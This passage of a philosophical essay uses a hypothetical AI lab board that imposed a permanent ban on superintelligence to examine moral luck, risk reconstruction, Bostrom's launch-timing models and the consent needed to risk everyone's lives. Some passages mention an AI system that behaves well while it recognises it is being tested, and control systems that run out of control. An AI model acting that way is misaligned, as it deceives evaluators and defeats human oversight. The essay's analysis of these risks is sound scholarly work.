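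It makes more sense to ask how much unnecessary risk the directors added, which was ten percentage points. If the catastrophe would have killed everyone alive, that is an expected toll of about 800 million deaths, in return for a somewhat better world if things went well. It would be hard to find a clearer case of a risk that no outcome can justify, though a judge who thought the ban was the safer option should set this argument aside.

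Even if this restriction applies, it doesn't settle how much blame the directors deserve. In Nagel's example, nothing could have justified Chamberlain's betrayal of the Czechs, but he would have had far less to answer for if Hitler had died. Similarly, a judge can hold that success could never have justified the ban and still wonder whether the directors who failed are worse than those who succeeded.

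### Writing both verdicts first

Nagel's other restriction is that if a moral verdict really depends on the result, someone could have stated it beforehand in conditional form. A parent who has left a baby in a running bath knows, while rushing upstairs, that doing so was awful if the baby has drowned and merely careless if it has not. Other people can make the same judgment just as easily.

Nagel argued against Williams that if success morally justified Gauguin, then anyone, including Gauguin's wife, could have truly said before he left that becoming a great painter would justify him and that failing would make his leaving unforgivable. Nagel doubted that Williams had shown this.

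To test the lab case this way, we can imagine an outsider who knows everything the directors knew and writes down both verdicts the day before the ban takes effect.

| What the outsider judges | If no catastrophe follows | If catastrophe follows |
|---|---|---|
| The choice, on the evidence | Narrowly wrong, even before counting the lack of a mandate | Narrowly wrong, even before counting the lack of a mandate |
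| The treatment of everyone else | The directors wronged them by gambling with their lives | The directors wronged them in the same way, and then harmed them |
| What the directors brought about | A good world under a permanent ban | The catastrophe |
| What the directors deserve | Disputed | Disputed |

The outsider can fill in the first three rows without any theory of moral luck. The directors' defenders have to fill in the last row with something like "If the ban works, the directors will deserve our thanks, and if it fails, they will have done something unforgivable." They should then ask whether they would have signed that statement before knowing the result.

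The equivalent statement about Nagel's revolutionary is believable partly because we assume that nothing else was likely to remove the regime. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the example, the regime will stay just as brutal if nobody rebels. Suppose instead that a peaceful reform movement had an 80% chance of removing the regime, and that the revolutionary chose a war with a 70% chance because he expected it to produce a slightly better constitution. It is much harder to promise him in advance that winning the war will justify him, and the directors were in the same position.

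The defenders' statement also has a practical defect. Jefferson could expect to hang if he lost, but if the ban had ended in catastrophe, there might have been nobody left to call the directors unforgivable, or no courts to try them. Directors who expected the world to judge them by results would have expected either gratitude or no judgment at all, so judging by results is a poor way to make people careful with everybody's lives.

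The defenders must also say in advance what counts as the ban working. If they praise the directors for a benefit that nobody mentioned beforehand, such as an improvement in relations between governments, they are choosing the standard to fit the result.

The test only identifies people whose verdict depends on already knowing the outcome, so a verdict can pass it and still be false. A burglar can write down beforehand that giving the money he steals to a hospital will justify him, and he will still be wrong.

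### Good intentions

The simplest view is that success makes no difference to the credit or blame a decider deserves. Kant seems to say this in a famous passage, where he writes that a good will would shine like a jewel even if it achieved nothing. Nagel assumed that Kant would say the same of a bad will, so that the successful and failed directors would deserve the same credit or blame.

Hartman, in *Kant Does Not Deny Resultant Moral Luck*, argues that nearly everybody has misread Kant here. The passage is about whether a person has a good will, which is plausibly a different question from how much praise or blame the person deserves. Elsewhere, Kant does count some results as a person's own doing. If I pay a debt on time and my creditor makes a fortune with the money, I get no credit, because I only did what I owed. If I generously pay early, the fortune counts in my favour. If I pay late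 and he goes bankrupt, the bankruptcy counts against me. But the good results of a wrongful act do not count in the wrongdoer's favour, so I get no credit if paying late happens to keep the money out of a bank that collapses.

*Kant's Philosophy of Moral Luck* (2021) also argues that it is a mistake to treat Kant as the enemy of moral luck. On this reading, if the directors wronged people by imposing the ban, they get no credit for the good world that followed, though they would have been responsible for a catastrophe. Hartman cites the philosopher Andrews Reath's explanation that people who do what they strictly owe act on the authority of morality, while people who break a strict duty act on their own authority and take on responsibility for what follows. This fits the board, which acted only on its own authority. If the directors had negotiated honestly and the talks had collapsed, they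 would have been better protected from blame, at least if they owed it to other people not to decide for them.

The asymmetry is attractive, but a judge cannot use it to decide whether the ban was wrongful, which has to be settled first and without looking at the result. Hartman also warns that Kant may mean only that a bad result belongs to the wrongdoer, not that it makes him deserve more blame. Kant goes further than most people would by holding wrongdoers responsible even for results they could not have foreseen. The lab case does not raise that problem, because the directors knew about the 30%.

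The Scottish philosopher Adam Smith agreed with the simple view in principle. He wrote that all the praise or blame anyone can justly give an action must belong to the "intention or affection of the heart". But he noticed that although we accept this maxim in general, the actual consequences strongly affect how we feel about particular cases.

Anyone who admires the successful directors should apply Smith's maxim to the failed ones too. If the successful directors deserve praise for their courage and their wish to prevent a disaster, the failed directors deserve the same praise, because they were just as brave and meant just as well. Few people would give that praise to a board that had destroyed the world, and anyone who wouldn't is probably praising the successful directors for the result.

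### What results reveal

Good intentions are not enough to escape blame, because people with good intentions can be careless. Rosebury (1995), in *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"*, counts carelessness about facts among the things we blame people for. Someone who means to help others also has a duty to find out whether an action is likely to help them, and the duty gets stricter as the stakes rise. It includes allowing for one's own bad track record or vested interest. Rosebury thinks people who sincerely believed that Hitler or Stalin was a benefactor of humanity may therefore still be to blame, if they did not try hard enough to learn the truth.

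On this view, we should judge people by what they knew when they acted and how hard they had tried to find out more. Rosebury applies this to Gauguin. Before leaving, Gauguin should ask whether he could become a great painter without abandoning his family, whether staying would make them happy, and whether guilt would ruin his work in the South Seas. He can't get certain answers, but by asking he can avoid the accusation that he did not bother. If he does his best and fails, he has made no moral error, and if he succeeds, he has no reason to congratulate himself on his conduct, because the success is "just gambler's luck".

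Rosebury also points out that someone can consistently believe it was good that the Democrats won the American presidency in 1960, that they would not have won without electoral irregularities, and that the people behind the irregularities were wrong. Likewise, people who are glad about the ban can still think the directors were wrong.

Rosebury offers an explanation for why we feel so differently about two people who were equally careless. When a baby drowns in the bath, Rosebury says, the parent feels both horror and self-reproach, and each makes the other worse. A parent whose baby survives the same carelessness has the same reason for self-reproach but nothing to be horrified by.

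Other philosophers point out that results are evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the usual example is murder. We rarely know how determined an attacker was, and a victim's death is some sign that he meant to kill. The philosopher Norvin Richards concluded that a culprit may be "lucky or unlucky in how clear his deserts are". On this view, a catastrophe would not have made the failed directors any worse, but it would have made people look for what they did wrong. Investigators would have gone through every email and found the engineer's warning that the board ignored, which goes unnoticed when a ban works.

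This is a good account of many real cases. It implies that a judge should look for the folder rather than trust the result, because a 70% gamble usually works for careless people too. In the lab case, the two boards were equally careful by stipulation, so the result is no evidence of which was better. Experiments suggest that people often infer carelessness from a bad result anyway.

The appeal to evidence cannot explain every kind of luck. If a man is dishonest because of how he was born and brought up, luck has caused his dishonesty, not merely revealed it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what luck-free thing could lie beneath that dishonesty. This is a problem for someone who wants to remove luck from morality altogether, but much less of one for a judge who only wants to know whether the ten good years make the directors better people.

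The philosopher Susan Wolf offers a different explanation of why we expect more from people who cause harm. She describes an unnamed virtue of taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions, even when one is not to blame for them. A negligent driver who has killed a child should do more for the family than the law requires, and we would think badly of him if he didn't. The failed directors would owe any survivors a great deal that the successful directors do not owe anyone. This difference in what they should do now may explain some of our feeling that the failed directors are more to blame.

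### To blame for more things

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman distinguishes what someone is responsible for (the scope of responsibility) from how responsible they are (its degree). If two men shoot at people in the same way, and one kills his target but a gust of wind saves the other's, only the first is responsible for a death. Zimmerman thinks both men are still equally to blame.

This makes it easier for a judge to deny moral luck without saying something silly. The judge can treat the failed and successful directors as equally blameworthy while acknowledging that only the failed directors brought about a catastrophe.

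Hartman doubts that how much someone is to blame can be separated so neatly from how many things he is to blame for. If someone is to blame for both a reckless act and a death, it is natural to think he is more to blame than someone to blame only for a reckless act.

Matt Talbert (2024), as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia, gives an argument that supports Zimmerman. Two assassins shoot a man. In one version either bullet alone would have killed him, and in another it took both. Philosophers disagree about in which version each assassin contributes more to the death, because they disagree about what causation is. Talbert thinks it absurd that we would have to settle that dispute to know how much blame the assassins deserve. So the size of someone's causal contribution does not affect how much blame they deserve, and if it doesn't, the outcome itself probably doesn't either.

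The directors' vote shows how plausible this is. If a board of seven votes unanimously for the ban, no single vote was necessary, but if it votes four to three, each of the four was. It would be strange to wait for the count before judging how badly a director behaved by voting yes.

Zimmerman's view is harder to accept when he applies it to circumstantial luck. He holds that a man who would freely have committed a murder, had he been less timid or heard the insult that would have provoked him, is as much to blame as a murderer, even though there is nothing he is to blame for. If so, every executive at a slower company who would have imposed the ban deserves as much blame as the directors who did. Critics reply that there may be no fact about what a person would freely have done, and that someone cannot be responsible without being responsible for something. A judge can apply Zimmerman's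 distinction to the two boards without following him this far, because both imposed the ban.

### The case for resultant luck

Some philosophers think the failed directors really are more to blame. Michael Moore notes that we resent people who cause harm more than people who merely risk it, and feel guiltier when we cause harm ourselves. He thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm deserve more blame. Smith observed the same feelings but thought they departed from a rule we accept, so the feelings alone do little to settle whether Moore is right.

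Moore also argues that the word "luck" confuses us. When we say that morality should be immune to luck, we mean freakish events, such as a hurricane-force wind that blows a bullet off course. A gunman who hits his target in normal conditions was not lucky in that sense, although he did not control the wind. By this standard the failed directors could not blame bad luck, because a 30% chance of failure is too high for failure to be a freak event. The successful directors could reply that success, at 70%, wasn't freakish either, and that they therefore deserve credit for the good result.

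Hartman's 2017 book defends resultant luck, a thesis that Hales calls traditional in a review, *In Defense of Moral Luck*. *Moral Luck Matters*, a summary of the book by the Lund Gothenburg Responsibility Project, describes two reckless drivers who drive in the same way, only one of whom kills a pedestrian. We believe that the killer is more blameworthy, but we also accept a principle that contradicts this. Hartman thinks this happens because we confuse two judgments. The killer is no worse a person than the other driver, because their characters are the same. But he may still be more to blame, because people can be blamed for the foreseeable results of their free choices as well as for the choices themselves. So even if the members of the two boards were equally bad people, it doesn't follow that they deserve the same blame.

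Hartman also argues by comparison. As Nyman summarizes it, if luck in someone's circumstances can affect blame in one case, and a case of luck in results is similar enough, then luck in results can affect blame too. In the lab case, most people would blame the directors who imposed the ban more than the directors of a slower company who would have done the same. If being ahead can make that much difference to what a board deserves, it is not obvious why the result should make none. Nyman thinks there is a principled way to deny that luck affects blame in Hartman's example of luck in circumstances, but that this does not defeat the general argument.

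Demirtas (2025), in *Drawing a Line*, defends what he calls the most popular position in the debate, which rejects luck in results but accepts that other kinds may count. In his view, only the other kinds can affect what makes a person responsible. This seems right about the two boards. Being ahead gave the directors a choice, and their temperaments affected how they made it. By the time the ban succeeded or failed, they had already done whatever they would be blamed for.

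If Hartman is right, though, the failed directors deserve extra blame for the catastrophe, which was a foreseeable result of their choice. The successful directors avoid that extra blame, but they still deserve blame for exposing everyone to the danger, just as a reckless driver who hits nobody deserves blame for his driving. The comparison with the drivers doesn't show that a reckless act becomes praiseworthy when nobody dies. To argue that the successful directors deserve credit, their defenders have to return to Nagel's revolutionary, but he had no better option.

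Success may earn another kind of credit. Nagel remarks in a note that the Nobel Prize does not go to people who turn out to be wrong, however brilliant their reasoning. He was writing about knowledge, where being right matters even though nobody fully controls whether they are right. A sound method would earn the company's engineers that kind of credit from other engineers, but it would not excuse the gamble, just as the investor's brilliant analysis did not excuse betting the infants' money.

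## Reconstructing the odds at the time of the decision

The lab case gives the odds in a table, but someone judging a real board's decision ten years later has to work out what chance the plan had on the day of the vote. Documents written before the vote are the best evidence, because people who know a plan succeeded tend to remember having expected it to.

### What the board had to go on

The minutes may record a single figure, such as 70%, and the judge should find out where it came from. If the safety team's own estimates ran from 45% to 80% and somebody chose 70% for the slides, the board knew less than the minutes suggest. What the engineers knew counts too, even if no director asked them, because the directors had the duty to find things out that Rosebury describes.

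The judge also needs to know what the board could easily have found out. In the earlier breakdown of the 70%, the company's control method had a 50% chance of being sound, and an unsound method had a 60% chance of ending in catastrophe. Suppose that three more months of testing would have shown whether the method was sound. The directors could then have imposed the ban if it was, which was worth 100, or negotiated if it wasn't, which was worth 72. Testing first was therefore worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 72 = 86, and would have cut the chance of catastrophe to 10%.

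The ban was only two points worse than the talks, but it was 16 points worse than testing first. If the directors could have run such a test, skipping it was a far bigger mistake than preferring the ban to the talks. Even a poor test would have helped. Testing first would still have been worth 78 points if the test passed every sound method and half of the unsound ones.

Tests of AI systems may be worse than that. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström points out that no finite amount of testing can cover every situation a system will meet in use. A system clever enough to recognise a test could also behave well until the test was over, so the testers could trust the result only if they already trusted the system. The judge should therefore ask what kind of test the company could have run. Three months of outsiders trying to break the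 enforcement systems would have been better evidence than three months of watching the systems behave normally.

Waiting can also be risky. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would rather wait. The directors would reply that their own delay might have been far more dangerous, since a rival could have built a superintelligence and lost control of it in the meantime. This is a fair point, but its force depends on how likely that was. Testing first beats negotiating at once as long as the chance of such a disaster during the three months is below about 16%, because 86 × 0.84 is roughly 72. If the risk had stayed at 16% every three months, rivals would have had about an even chance of destroying the world within a year, and directors who believed this would presumably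 have warned someone.

Boards also tend to remember having fewer options than they had. The directors could have imposed a ban that lapsed after ten years unless governments renewed it, which would have stopped their rivals just as well during that time. If nobody proposed this, the judge should ask why. The ban they imposed has to be better than the best alternative open to the board, even if the board never discussed it.

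### The best drug and the best bet

Philosophers disagree about what the judge should do with the odds after reconstructing them. Frank Jackson published the standard example in 1991. A doctor called Jill has a patient with a skin complaint that is unpleasant but won't kill him. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which.

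Jill should obviously prescribe A, even though it is the only drug she can be certain is not the best. Objectivists use the fact-relative sense of "right", so they have to say that prescribing A is wrong and that Jill knows it. For prospectivists, who use the evidence-relative sense, the right choice is the best bet. Even if we greatly understate how bad death is by valuing a cure at 100, relief at 90 and death at 0, A has an expected value of 90 and the other two drugs have 50 each.

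Objectivists can reply that a conscientious doctor considers how bad a wrong act would be as well as how likely she is to act rightly, so she accepts a small wrong for certain rather than toss a coin over her patient's life. They can also point to how people give advice. If a chemist who knows which drug is which rings Jill and says "You ought to give him B", he seems to be correcting her view of what she ought to do, not answering some other question. Prospectivists answer that the call gives her new evidence, which changes her best bet.

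In the lab case, the ban was worth 70 and the talks 72. Splitting the odds into the four ways things could have gone helps show how each side interprets these values. The figures assume that whether the ban would work was independent of whether the talks would.

| What would have happened | Chance | Ban | Talks | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both would have worked | 56% | 100 | 90 | Ban, by 10 |
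| Only the ban would have worked | 14% | 100 | 0 | Ban, by 100 |
| Only the talks would have worked | 24% | 0 | 90 | Talks, by 90 |
| Neither would have worked | 6% | 0 | 0 | Neither |

Since the ban worked, one of the top two rows describes the directors' situation, and an objectivist concludes that they did the right thing. An objectivist can't settle whether the failed board did wrong, because nobody knows how its talks would have gone. There was a one in five chance that the talks would have collapsed too, in which case its directors did no worse than they would have done by negotiating.

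A prospectivist judges both boards alike, since each chose an option worth two points less than the one it rejected. The gap is this small only if a 10-point gain counts as exactly ten times as important as a 1-point gain, even when the alternative is the end of the world. Anyone who gives extra weight to avoiding the worst outcome will consider the ban a clearer mistake.

The table also shows why "do whatever will most likely turn out to be right" is bad advice. The ban would have been the better option in 70% of cases and the talks in only 24%, so directors who mostly wanted to be proved right would have chosen the ban. But the ban was the worse bet, because its expected value relative to the talks was 0.56 × 10 + 0.14 × 100 − 0.24 × 90 = −2.

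Objectivists can accept nearly all of this. They will say that the ban was right and that conscientious directors would not have imposed it. That position is consistent, but the company's defenders can't use it to justify how the directors made the decision.

### Two bombs

All this assumes that someone could have put sensible numbers on the risk. Physicists in the 1940s and 1950s were much better placed to do this than anyone forecasting superintelligence, and they had mixed results.

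Some of the scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the air and end life on Earth. According to Häggström, three physicists studied this possibility and concluded that it was very unlikely. They added that the argument was complex and lacked experimental support, which made further work "highly desirable". The project went ahead with the Trinity test in July 1945, and the atmosphere did not ignite.

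A judge should check the dates in this story, as in any file. Häggström presents the report as something the physicists wrote before the test, but he dates it to 1946, the year after. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, also dates the investigation to 1946, and says that it was about thermonuclear explosions, which can be far more powerful than Trinity was. The famous caveat may well reflect doubts from before the test, but a judge would need the calculations from the time to establish what anyone knew in July 1945.

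Popular accounts often say that the physicists set a limit of three in a million on the chance of destroying the Earth. The figure comes from an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientific leaders, that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. In her account, Compton would have stopped the work if the chance had been higher, and the calculations came out slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, later rejected the story and said that they had ruled ignition out altogether. An interview published fourteen years after the Trinity test is weak evidence for a precise number, especially when a colleague who knew the calculations disagreed.

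The physicists also had no direct way to calculate a probability of three in a million. They had to compare how fast burning air would gain energy with how fast it would lose it. That comparison gives a margin of safety, and turning the margin into a probability requires guessing how likely they were to have made a mistake. Even as a limit, the figure was less cautious than it sounds. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to an average of about 7,000 deaths.

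In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll. According to Nielsen, the designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. They thought that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb, would do nothing, but it turned into tritium, a fuel for the explosion, much faster than they expected. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation and killed many, though the number of deaths is disputed.

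Nielsen is glad that the physicists made their mistake about lithium and not about whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The designers of Castle Bravo were not careless, and they presumably had good reasons for predicting 6 megatons. But their calculation left out an important lithium reaction, so nobody could have found the mistake by checking the arithmetic.

The two tests show why a tiny calculated risk is hard to believe, though they are too few to show how often experts are wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that the chance of a disaster includes the chance that the calculation is mistaken. Suppose a calculation puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake, and a one in 100 chance of disaster if it does, the real risk is about one in a million. That is a thousand times the calculated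 figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake.

The judge should ask how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the decision. A bomb designer whose yield is off by a factor of two and a half has a disaster, as happened at Castle Bravo, but a physicist who finds that air loses energy a hundred times faster than it gains it could safely make the same error. The directors had hardly any margin, because their two options were nearly tied. If there was a one in ten chance that the engineers had missed something like lithium-7, and the ban would then have had only a 30% chance, its value falls to 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 30 = 66. The talks could have had a hidden flaw too, but when talks fail, someone can usually try again.

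Häggström notices a similar caveat in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The researchers wrote that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that "further research is needed" on these risks. Scientists routinely write this, so a judge shouldn't treat it as a confession. The judge would learn more from whether anyone then did the research and how long it would have taken.

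### Surgery or Russian roulette

The directors' ban blocked superintelligence, but many other people have asked whether building it would be worth the risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that building it is more like having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill you than like playing Russian roulette. Whether the patient consented to the surgery is a separate question. He reasons that everyone now alive will die anyway, at a rate of about 170,000 people a day, and that a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure ageing.

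His simplest model compares never building superintelligence with building it at once. Without it, people have on average about 40 years left. If it goes well, he assumes, everyone will have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they live, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that it kills everybody immediately. Building it increases life expectancy if

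(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. At a 95% chance of catastrophe, the average person would still gain, because 0.05 × 1,400 = 70 years is more than 40.

In the general version, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. Launching at once is then better whenever

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

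If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit on acceptable risk would be 33%. Many fewer than 1,400 years would therefore be enough to justify a frightening risk, but the 97% limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure.

Bostrom doesn't think "now or never" is the real choice, so he adds time. People go on dying while they wait, but safety research makes the launch less dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r, the best time to launch is

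t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

and if this comes out negative, the best time is now. With a 50% chance of catastrophe today that falls by 5% of its value each year, the answer is to wait almost nine years. By then the chance will have dropped to about 32%.

If the chance of catastrophe starts at 95% instead, with the same rate of progress, people should wait about 21 years, and the chance at launch is again 32%. In this model, people stop waiting when another year of safety work would save fewer lives than ordinary deaths would take in that year. The risk at launch therefore depends on how quickly waiting makes AI safer, not on how dangerous it was to begin with. If safety improves by less than about 0.06% a year, waiting is almost useless, and the best choice at 95% is to launch immediately.

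His more elaborate models allow for people caring less about the distant future, getting less from each extra year of life, and learning from safety tests. In many of these models, the best choice is to pause for a few months or years once the system exists, because researchers can learn much more by studying the system itself. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe passes the tests in his model 80% of the time, so a company could not learn much from a single pass.

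### What the arithmetic leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's models count only people who are alive now, so human extinction is no worse in them than everyone alive dying at the same time. Häggström and many other people also care about future generations. He also thinks most people would find it absurd to accept a 95% chance, or even a 1% chance, of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom says explicitly that he counts only existing people, and Häggström sees this as a way to publish a reckless conclusion while being able to disown it.

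One commenter in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* worried about outcomes worse than death, such as a few powerful people using obedient AI to dominate everyone else forever. If the simple model includes a 20% chance of 1,400 years of a life as bad as the good outcome would be good, the highest acceptable chance of extinction falls from 97% to about 57%.

Others asked about different ways to live longer, such as ordinary medical research or preserving people's brains until someone can revive them. Bostrom agrees that progress of this kind would be a reason to wait. He writes that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, when AI would be much safer. His critics complain that he doesn't estimate how likely such progress is, even though his argument relies heavily on the assumption that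 nothing else will save the people now dying.

The most useful reply came from a commenter who recoded the basic timing model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. The commenter found that this fairly modest sacrifice changed the results greatly. In the earlier example, where the chance of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, launching after nine years gives an average of about 774 more years of life. People willing to accept 10% less could wait about 22 years, which would halve the chance of catastrophe at launch from 32% to 16%.

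Bostrom answers that he wouldn't defend counting only existing people as the correct view overall, but he thinks it may be one part of a better view, and so worth working out separately. He also writes, correctly, that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and it would be unfair to quote the 97% as a risk he recommends. But the comparison with surgery is much more memorable than this caveat, and a board could easily put the comparison in a presentation and leave the caveat out.

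The directors of the lab company couldn't use Bostrom's model to defend a permanent ban on superintelligence, which leaves people with the 40 years they already had. A 30% chance of catastrophe lowers that to 0.7 × 40 = 28 years on average, well under the 70 years they could expect from building superintelligence at a 95% chance of extinction. If the directors counted all future generations, avoiding extinction would matter far more than the lifespans of people alive today. Häggström quotes an older estimate of Bostrom's that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, which would make a one in a million chance of extinction as bad as ten billion deaths. The board's choice of whom to count could therefore matter much more than its estimate of the odds, and the judge should check that the board made this choice before seeing which option came out ahead.

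### Two per cent, again and again

Häggström describes a simpler way to judge the gamble, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2023. Aaronson asks people for their "Faust parameter", the highest chance of human extinction they would accept to keep developing AI. His own is 2%. He reasons that many other things could wipe out humanity, and that this risk is worth taking for the hope that AI will save us from them.

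Taking a 2% risk from AI is reasonable, roughly, if AI would lower the risk from everything else by more than two percentage points. If there is a 10% chance that something else destroys humanity, AI would have to remove more than a fifth of that danger. So a person who names a Faust parameter is also making a claim about nuclear war, pandemics and what AI could do about them, and anyone judging the decision can ask for the evidence.

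Häggström's main worry is that companies will apply the 2% to each new model separately. If GPT-5 may carry a 2% risk, then presumably so may GPT-6 and every other company's models. He warns that after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. The chance of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% after ten releases and falls below 50% at the 35th. To keep the total risk over 35 releases to 2%, each could carry a risk of at most about one in 1,700.

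The multiplication is correct only if the risk from each release is independent of the others. If the 2% mostly reflects doubt about a single fact, such as whether systems of a certain type turn on people at all, then surviving the first release would be good evidence that they don't, and the tenth would add very little risk. But if each model is more powerful than the last, surviving the early releases is little evidence that later ones are safe, and the risk per release might well rise. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Häggström's conclusion holds in either case, because someone who allows 2% per release has not decided how much risk to allow in total.

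Aaronson's parameter is about AI development as a whole, so Häggström's warning is for people who misuse it. Häggström won't name a figure of his own, but he says it is far above 10⁻³⁰, since people accept greater dangers whenever they cross a street, and far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

A permanent ban needs the same scrutiny, because it has to keep working. If the 30% chance of catastrophe covered only the first ten years, it understates the danger of a ban that nobody can ever end. A 0.1% yearly chance that the enforcement systems run out of control adds up to a 50% chance in just under 700 years, and a 1% yearly chance does so in 69 years. The judge should find out what period the board's figure covered. If no one at the company asked, the company did not really know the odds of a permanent ban.

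### How far to trust the numbers

Nobody has a record of superintelligences getting out of control or of permanent worldwide bans, so a figure such as 2% or 70% summarizes somebody's judgment. Bookmakers can give good odds on a horse because horses run many races. Häggström says there are no reliable estimates of the risk of releasing a new AI model, and he concludes that developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release one.

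Writing down the numbers is still useful because it forces people to say what they believe and lets others check whether their decision follows from it. The company's decision didn't follow from its own figures. But the judge should work with ranges. If the directors could honestly have put the ban's chance of success anywhere from 60% to 80%, and the talks' chance anywhere from 70% to 90%, the ban was worth between 60 and 80 and the talks between 63 and 81. Those ranges overlap almost completely, so no one could say with confidence which was the better bet.

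The directors could not know their chances to within two points, which weakens both the charge that they misjudged the odds and their defence. They therefore had no good evidence that the ban was better than the talks, but they did know that the ban was the option they could never correct if they were wrong.

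## Checking who had the authority to take the risk

Suppose the ban had been much more likely to work, with a 95% chance of success. Its expected value would have been 95, compared with 72 for the talks, so it would have been the better bet, but the directors would still have been making it for eight billion people who had not asked them to.

A doctor who knows which drug will cure her patient may try to persuade him to take it, but she may not inject him by force. Thinking that her knowledge entitles her to do so is an example of what the philosopher David Estlund calls the "expert/boss fallacy". Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains the fallacy as the mistake of thinking that superior knowledge automatically gives someone legitimate authority.

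Experts can have authority over other people, but somebody has to give it to them. Central banks and constitutional courts make decisions for millions of people who never voted for their members. Rost points out that this works because a legislature or an electorate can watch how the institution uses its power and take it back. A judge should therefore look in the company's files for who gave the directors their power, and check whether those people could withdraw it.

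Nobody gave the directors power over the world, and nobody can take it away from them. Their power would be just as permanent if every parliament on Earth had voted for the ban. Such a vote would have answered most of the complaint from people alive at the time, but their great-grandchildren could not have taken part in it.

Authority also comes in degrees. If the president of the United States had ordered the ban, Americans could have voted the president out at the next election, but people in Brazil would have had no such recourse. An order from sixty governments representing most of humanity would have had more authority. A judge who finds a partial mandate should say which people it covered.

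### A danger that never arrived

The directors' defenders may reply that nobody got hurt.

Suppose a tenant stores a crate of illegal fireworks in the cellar of a block of flats for a month and then takes it away. Nothing explodes, and his neighbours never find out. Did he wrong them?

The American philosopher John Oberdiek, who wrote *Imposing Risk* (2017), would say that he did. In Oberdiek's view, people have an interest in being able to choose among safe options, and exposing them to danger takes some of those options away, even if nobody is injured. While the crate was in the cellar, the neighbours could not safely sleep at home, although they had every reason to think they could.

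But if the fuses were damp and the crate could never have gone off, sleeping at home was safe all along. Oberdiek avoids this objection by treating risk as relative to the evidence. That seems sensible, because the full facts include whether each harm happens, so judging by them would leave hardly any risks.

Other philosophers, such as Stephen Perry, deny that a risk of harm is itself a harm. Someone who agrees with them, and who thinks that only harm gives anyone a grievance, can still condemn the tenant, because a rule against keeping fireworks in cellars saves lives. But they have to say that he broke a good rule without wronging his neighbours. In the lab case, they would have to say that the failed directors wronged everybody by running the risk and the successful directors wronged nobody, although both boards imposed the same risk on the same number of people.

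Oberdiek's account doesn't fit the lab case perfectly either. The talks carried a 20% chance of catastrophe, so the directors increased a risk people already faced rather than taking away a safe option. But people can still object to that increase.

Philosophers who judge acts by the complaints that individuals could make disagree about whether to count those complaints before or after the outcome is known. In a case Johann Frick discussed in 2015, a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. One vaccine will certainly save every child but leave them all with a bad leg. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of a full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. Before anyone knows the outcome, every parent could reasonably prefer the second vaccine. But if it is used, about a thousand children will die, and each of them seems to have a far stronger complaint than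 a child with a bad leg would have had. Frick argues for counting the complaints beforehand.

The ban does not set winners against losers like this, because everyone survives or dies together, but the timing of complaints still matters. Before the vote, anyone on Earth could have complained that the directors were about to add to the danger for a benefit nobody had asked them to pursue. Ten years later, the gamble has killed no one. If only complaints made afterwards counted, it would have wronged no one, even though it risked everyone's life. Complaints about risk therefore have to count from the moment someone takes the risk.

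People can also complain that the ban binds them, which was certain from the start. Rost describes a tradition in political philosophy, associated with Philip Pettit, that defines freedom as the absence of anyone with the power to interfere with you arbitrarily. On this view, people without effective control over such a power are unfree even if it never hurts them, so those living under the company's machines have a complaint even if the machines behave perfectly.

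### Eight billion signatures

The obvious remedy is to ask people first, as doctors do. Häggström considers extending informed consent from medicine to technologies that endanger everyone, but reports a difficulty that the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson raised. If every person has a veto, large projects become impossible, since even one refusal in a million would mean 8,000 vetoes among eight billion people. But if people don't have a veto, Hansson thinks we should not call the arrangement informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

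The directors can use this difficulty in their defence. The rival who might have lost control of a superintelligence had no more consent than they did. If everyone on Earth had held a veto over superintelligence, somebody would surely have used it, and nobody would have needed a ban. The directors can therefore say they were only enforcing a refusal on other people's behalf. This is partly right, because stopping someone from endangering others requires less permission than endangering them. But the directors stopped their rivals in a way that was itself dangerous, and nobody had the chance to refuse that danger.

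They could also claim that people would have agreed to the ban if asked. Their own figures make this hard to believe, since people who understood the figures and wanted the best odds would have chosen the talks.

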